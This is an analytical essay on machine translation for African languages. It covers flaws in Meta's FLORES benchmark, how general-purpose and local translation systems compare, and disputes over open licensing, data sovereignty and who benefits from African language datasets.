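Other researchers have found many errors in Meta's benchmark. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), native speakers reviewed the public sentences. In Hausa, 632 of the 997 sentences in one part needed correction, but only 70 of 1,012 in the other. Some of the wrong word choices matched Google Translate's, so the reviewers suspected machine translation, much as Hadgu had for Amharic. One sentence translated the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood into Hausa as "planned parents". The isiZulu text needed corrections in about a fifth of sentences, and the Northern Sotho text in 6 to 7%.

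In *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), Taguchi, Mai and colleagues asked one native speaker per language to judge 50 sentences from FLORES+, the current version of FLORES. The Asante Twi speaker judged 27 correct and found no critical errors in the rest. The speaker of Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar, judged only one correct. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) had already reported misspellings and wrong tone marks in the Yorùbá text.

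Better proofreading would not fix the benchmark's choice of subjects. Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru had complained that it mostly used names like Trafalgar Square and Harvard Law School, and almost none that mattered locally. Taguchi's reviewers had similar trouble with the benchmark's sports reports. The Twi and Jinghpaw speakers didn't know how to translate "season" in the sporting sense, and Jinghpaw has no widely accepted term for a pit stop.

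The choice of test text can change the ranking of systems. Taguchi and colleagues trained Jinghpaw models on natural, high-quality translations. The models did poorly on FLORES+ but much better on a separate test the team built from more relevant text. A local system that handles text about clinics and markets well could also score poorly if its training data included no reports on motor racing. These checks did not cover Amharic or Tigrinya, so the size of any such effect in those languages is unknown.

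A direct public reply from Meta to the 2023 audit is hard to find. Alastruey and colleagues still present NLLB as proof that "high-quality" translation can extend to 200 languages, but they concede that BLEU fails to capture whether a translation keeps the meaning. They introduce BOUQuET, a benchmark that began with sentences written in several languages and now covers 275 languages. This partly answers the complaint about English-centred tests, whether or not the audit prompted it.

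### General-purpose models and fine-tuning in 2026

The scores from 2021 to 2023 are out of date. Small local systems now compete with general-purpose chatbots as well as translation models like NLLB-200. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT beat NLLB on just 6% of low-resource languages. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, but very unevenly across languages.

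In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked people to rate translations from English. Translations into Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers, scored 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while those into Fongbe, a much smaller language spoken mainly in Benin, scored 1.0 to 2.2. The Hausa result is strong evidence against Hadgu's claim that a tool for everything can do nothing well, but the complaint still holds for Fongbe speakers. Newer automatic measures might not reveal this gap. One of them, BERTScore, rated the sentences within each language as so similar that it could barely distinguish good translations from bad.

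Moore and colleagues, including Azunre, tested 19 general-purpose models on 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which they found had never appeared in a major translation benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average BLEU score of 24.60, but no model combined high scores with consistent results across languages. The test sentences all came from the Bible, which some models had probably seen in training, and nobody rated the translations by hand. The study also did not test Azunre's own translation system, Khaya.

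There doesn't appear to be a public test of Lesan or Khaya against the best models of late 2026. Both of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones probably do better. Any claim that small local systems still match the large ones on Amharic, Tigrinya or Twi, or that they have fallen behind, therefore relies on old results.

Speech is even harder to judge. Moore and colleagues cite a study of Akan, the language group that includes Twi, in which speech recognisers worked best on the kind of speech they had trained on. This favours developers who have recordings of elders and of dialects, which Lesan is trying to collect. Meta has a speech recogniser for a very large number of languages, and Alastruey and colleagues propose connecting it to their translation system. There seems to be no public comparison of Meta's recogniser with Lesan's.

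Developers can also combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a large, open multilingual model on data for their own language. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) describes such a system, with a tokenizer designed for Tigrinya. A tokenizer divides words into the pieces that a model processes. If it splits *betka*, "your house", into *bet* and *ka*, the model can reuse what it has learned about "house" and "your". The researchers report better translations with this method. Part of their training data came from Meta's NLLB collection.

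Fine-tuning helps most where the original model is weakest. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a small version of Meta's Llama model that was fine-tuned on 31 African languages. Before fine-tuning, its average BLEU score was 2.27. Afterward, it had a basic ability to translate languages such as Fula and Wolof. Google Translate stayed far ahead on Kinyarwanda and slightly ahead on Swahili, both of which have much more data.

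Meta's latest results partly support Hadgu's argument. Alastruey and colleagues found that their translation models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, matched or beat a general-purpose model with 70 billion. They conclude that "specialization, not scale" is perhaps the more reliable path to good multilingual translation. However, they mean specialising in translation, and their models still cover a huge number of languages. They also found that fine-tuning on a particular language could improve the results further, and a company like Lesan could use its dialect recordings and carefully checked books for this.

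For now, adding local data to a broad model looks like the most promising technical approach. But Lesan can't simply build a business on NLLB-200, because Meta released it under a licence that prohibits commercial use.

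## Who should control language data, and who gains when it is open?

Hadgu told a United Nations conference on open science that large technology firms are hijacking the word "open". Hadgu's slides describe a cycle, using NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language translation model, as the example. In this cycle, a firm releases an overhyped "open" model, and its results become the standard. Local developers then have to release their own data, which the firm reuses to tighten its control.

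There is good evidence that large firms reuse open African data. Azunre says in *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre* that Meta built NLLB-200 partly on Twi datasets that his group, Ghana NLP, had released. Public data can also be reused in later models. For Meta's 2026 translation system, Alastruey and colleagues assembled a mixture that roughly reproduces NLLB-200's training data. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) write that developers have trained large language models on Masakhane's datasets, but that what the models learned is available only through commercial services. Meta gives more back, since researchers can download NLLB-200 for free, but Lesan can't sell a product built on it.

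It's less clear what forces local developers to release their data, but the most obvious pressure comes from funders. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the most widely used open licences, acknowledged in February 2026 that funders often require researchers to let anyone reuse their data, either with credit or with no conditions. Funders would probably ask for this even if Meta had made modest claims about NLLB-200.

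### Has hype cost local companies money?

Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru offer little evidence in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* for their claim that hype "siphons resources away" from organisations such as Lesan and Ghana NLP. They don't name an investor who pulled out or a grant that went elsewhere, and in their conclusion they call reduced investment only "one potential outcome". Hadgu and Azunre run these organisations, so they may well know of cases, but they also have an interest in the claim being believed.

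Azunre's interview is more specific, though mainly about publicity. He says Ghanaian media houses have quoted his group up to $10,000 for a media campaign, while covering Meta's "inferior solution" for free. He also complains of potential investors who want to own everything his group does "for peanuts". That is a real obstacle, but it has more to do with investors' low regard for local talent than with hype about NLLB-200.

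Azunre also says Google has given Ghana NLP more than $50,000 in two payments. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Building a more equitable AI design for underrepresented languages*, the Huniki Federation, an alliance that includes Lesan and Khaya, has attracted attention from investors. This evidence doesn't show what Lesan would have raised if Meta had never released its model. Azunre's account is first-hand evidence that hype draws attention away from local groups, but it is still an inference that they lose funding as a result.

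### HornMT and JW300

Hadgu accuses Meta of training on his test set, failing to credit it, and using religious texts without a licence.

The test set is HornMT, a benchmark that Hadgu and two colleagues published in 2022 for Oromo, Amharic, Tigrinya, Somali and Afar. The charge is plausible because translated text in Tigrinya or Afar is so scarce that a developer would want every available sentence. Hadgu's slides state it in one line without further evidence, and the 2023 audit doesn't mention HornMT. But Costa-jussà and colleagues released scripts that recreate NLLB-200's training data, so others can check the charge.

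Training a translation system on a test set makes its score unreliable, because the system can memorise the answers. Suppose a system translates 60% of new sentences acceptably, but has memorised good translations of 300 of the 1,000 sentences in a test. It gets those 300 right and 60% of the other 700, for a total of 720, or 72%. A system that scores 65% without having trained on the test looks worse, although it would translate new sentences better.

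Meta reported its main results on its own benchmark, FLORES-200, so memorising HornMT would have done little to raise NLLB-200's published scores. But it would mislead anyone who later used HornMT to compare NLLB-200 with Lesan. Open licences generally permit training, so Hadgu's complaint is about scientific practice more than law. A benchmark's creators can protect it by keeping some of the translations private and scoring other people's systems on request, though outsiders then can't check those translations for errors.

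The missing credit could be a legal matter, depending on HornMT's licence. Hadgu calls the dataset open and freely available, but his slides don't name the licence. The Creative Commons licence CC BY lets anyone use a dataset if they credit its makers, while CC0 doesn't require credit. In either case, researchers are expected by custom to cite the dataset.

The religious text is JW300, a collection in some 300 languages that researchers extracted from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. For many African languages, it was one of the few large sources of matched sentences. The site's terms forbid text and data mining, the automated collection and analysis of text. According to *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022), the corpus was unavailable by January 2022 because its distributors lacked permission. The problem was therefore public six months before Meta published NLLB-200, though Meta could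 have obtained a copy earlier.

Masakhane, the grassroots research network, relied on JW300 too. The case study *Masakhane* describes how the network's members wrote scripts to download the corpus and used it to train their early translation models. The organisers later asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission and were refused. Masakhane stopped using the corpus, abandoned some translation projects and began collecting its own data. Its experience makes Meta's alleged use look less unusual, although Meta has far more money for lawyers and alternatives.

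The law may also treat Meta and a volunteer in Nairobi differently. In the United States, a developer can argue that training on copyrighted text is "fair use", which needs no permission. The European Union lets research organisations mine text for science even where a website's terms forbid it. Most African countries have no clear equivalent. Even if Hadgu is right that Meta had no licence, Meta could have acted lawfully. A volunteer in Nairobi who did the same thing for no profit could have taken a greater legal risk.

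### The case for open data

A small company can't record thousands of hours of speech in every language it might serve. In 2025 the African Next Voices project released 9,000 hours of conversation in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa (Semafor, *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa*, 2025). Any developer can now start from these recordings, which average 500 hours per language.

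*WaxalNet* (2026) did something similar with WAXAL, an open speech collection. It adapted recognisers to spontaneous speech in 19 African languages without having to record anyone. Native speakers volunteered to judge the results without pay, though those who contributed enough could become co-authors. Companies can use most of the resulting models.

Openness also lets outsiders check the work, as Hadgu did with NLLB-200. They could not audit Lesan's training corpus in the same way unless Lesan opened it.

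Restrictions can hurt the people they are meant to protect. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) draws around 11,000 of its 24,905 Yorùbá sentences from two collections that forbid commercial use. The sentences were then split, shortened and edited so heavily that fewer than 1,000 could later be traced to their source. Because the restricted part could not be separated, commercial use of the whole corpus had to be forbidden, which prevents a Nigerian startup as well as Google from building a product on it.

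Van Gassen (2026) checked more than 20 families of African datasets in *Open but Incompatible* and found that such licensing problems are common. Data under some licences cannot be combined in one published dataset, and a ban on adaptations rules out even splitting the text into words for a program. WAXAL is presented as CC BY, but its own dataset card contradicts this. Students, unlike large firms, usually have no lawyers to sort this out.

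Whoever controls language data may not represent the people who speak the language. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), when researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for material in local languages, they were told they would first need a licensing agreement because someone might commercialise the results.

Another argument for openness is cultural. IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025) records the Ghanaian adviser Elikplim Sabblah telling a United Nations forum that proverbs and stories have no private owner in African oral tradition, so language data and models should be open to all. Supporters of control also start from shared ownership, but they conclude that the community should decide who uses the data.

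### Licences that treat users differently

Data sovereignty is the principle that a community should decide how others collect, use and share data about it or from it. The term belongs to a wider movement. In his slides, Hadgu instead uses the terms "open science" and "community rooted approach".

In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, the legal scholars Okorie and Omino (2025) argue that equal licence terms are unfair when users have unequal means. In a story they base on conversations with African developers, four friends and their collaborators build a dataset in 20 languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, and a global firm quickly turns it into a translation tool that local schools and startups can't afford.

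A firm with computers, engineers and customers can bring out a product while the friends are still applying for grants, so the friends may find no market left even though they can still use their dataset. Whether speakers end up worse off depends partly on the price. If the firm's tool were free and good, speakers might gain a lot even if the local company failed.

Okorie and Omino led the drafting of the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence in 2024 to give developers in poorer countries better terms. The table compares it with common Creative Commons licences.

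| Licence | User in Ethiopia | User in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | No conditions | No conditions |
| CC BY | Give credit | Give credit |
| CC BY-SA | Give credit and share adaptations on the same terms | The same |
| CC BY-NC | Give credit and make no commercial use | The same |
| Nwulite Obodo | Give credit and share adaptations on the same terms | The same, and provide a benefit that the data's owners choose |

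The benefit can be money, access to computers or a role for the dataset's makers in building the product. Who owes it depends on the World Bank's list of high-income countries. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*, points out that China is not on that list, so a large Chinese AI company would owe nothing extra. The South African company Lelapa AI wanted to distinguish Africa from everywhere else, and did so in its own licence, Esethu.

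Published accounts differ on what commercial use the Nwulite Obodo licence allows. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside those countries. Tarkowski found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), which describes a Setswana dataset, says that the licence supports non-commercial research and requires commercial users to approach the dataset's creators first. If Okorie and Omino are right, an Ethiopian company couldn't sell Ethiopians a translator trained on such data, which would be a strange result for a licence meant to help local developers. It would also be unclear whether Lesan, which has had teams in both Germany and Ethiopia, counts as a user in a developing country.

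The biggest weakness of licensing is enforcement. If a Californian firm downloaded speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language, and mixed it with recordings in 100 other languages, the owners would have to discover this, prove it and pay for a lawsuit abroad. Okorie and Omino concede that licensors may be unable to trace violators, and they suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for AI developers. Owners can also require users to request access before downloading, which at least creates a record of who has the data.

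The first community to adopt the licence worked on Dholuo speech at Maseno University in Kenya, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. The dataset's creators chose the licence in workshops. The Setswana dataset followed in 2026. It's too early to know whether the licence will benefit either community much.

An earlier model is the Kaitiakitanga Licence, which the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media in New Zealand wrote for its language data. The licence treats Te Hiku Media as a guardian of the data and requires benefits to flow back to the community. Its creators argue that simply making their data open would further allow them to be "colonised digitally".

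### Founders or speakers as owners

Hadgu wants African founders to own language technology, but founders and speakers can have different interests. Lesan sells access to its translation system, and the startup investor Entrepreneur First promotes the company as having the largest datasets in the world for its first two languages. Data that competitors can't get is valuable to such a company, so it has a commercial reason to keep control of its data, whatever its contributors prefer.

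If Google offered to buy Lesan, its owners could presumably sell the datasets along with the company. The dialect speakers who supplied the data could stop the sale only if their contracts gave them that right. Local ownership may keep profits and jobs nearer home, but it doesn't by itself give speakers a say. At the United Nations forum, Omino distinguished the people who speak a language from the developers who build datasets, and said speakers should decide what benefit they want. Another panellist, Deshni Govender, noted that exploitation also happens within African countries.

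A project in Papua New Guinea goes much further towards collective control. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language with about 10,000 speakers. The platform grew out of a WhatsApp group, whose administrators now review the translations. Seventy-seven translators have produced more than 12,000 sentence pairs. Members in the cities, who tend to have more money, pay into a prize fund for the villagers who do most of the translating. The technology has cost less than $20 in total.

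Olewale and colleagues propose judging projects by who starts, designs and runs them, and who governs the data. They place Vavanagi at the highest of five levels because the community does all four. They don't rate Lesan, but it would probably do well on the first three, since Hadgu comes from Tigray and the company works with speakers. But the company seems to control the data.

Vavanagi would be hard to copy for Tigrinya. Ten thousand people can settle a lot through a WhatsApp group, but Tigrinya has about 10 million speakers across Ethiopia and Eritrea, and Eritrean troops fought in Tigray during the recent war. No single body could easily speak for all of them. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the AI Now Institute that even within one community, younger people may want to digitise a language while elders say "absolutely not". She suggests involving state-recognised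 language councils and respecting a refusal, but admits she has no full answer to who owns a language.

A more workable arrangement for Tigrinya might be for the contributors to each dataset to own it jointly and license it to Lesan and others for a fee. They would control their own recordings without claiming to own the language.

### Who pays, and on what terms

Much of the new money for African language data comes from large firms, foundations and foreign governments. Google.org, the Gates Foundation and British and Canadian public funders support the Masakhane Hub's call for datasets in 50 languages (Onyeagoro, 2026, *Masakhane Hub Launches RFP to Build AI Datasets for 50 African Languages*). Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 projects in the Hub's grant programme with Microsoft and other funders. Organisations based in African countries lead 21 of them, and organisations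 in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates lead the other five. One Ugandan project includes Tigrinya.

Govender said that Google's grant to Ghana NLP came with few conditions, but the 26 projects must release open resources that the funders can reuse. This requirement fits part of Hadgu's cycle quite well, although the data will also be available to his company and to every university in Africa.

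The openness requirement is hard to reconcile with the Hub's own principles. In Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, the Hub says that developers must use data only for purposes that contributors agreed to. But an open licence generally permits uses that nobody foresaw. A woman who records herself for a maternal health app may not expect an advertising company to train a model on her voice, or a police force to use it to improve surveillance. Data protection law might stop some of these uses, but Chair has warned that such laws are still undeveloped in some countries.

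Some people inside the large firms accept the criticism. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), many of them Google researchers, warn in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that collecting language data can repeat colonial exploitation. They recommend community partnerships, though their advice doesn't bind Google. Meta helped to fund Okorie and Omino's research on licensing.

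Okorie and Omino ask funders to let grant recipients choose from a range of licences instead of prescribing one. This would cost Google.org or Microsoft little money, but they could no longer count on free use of the data they paid for.
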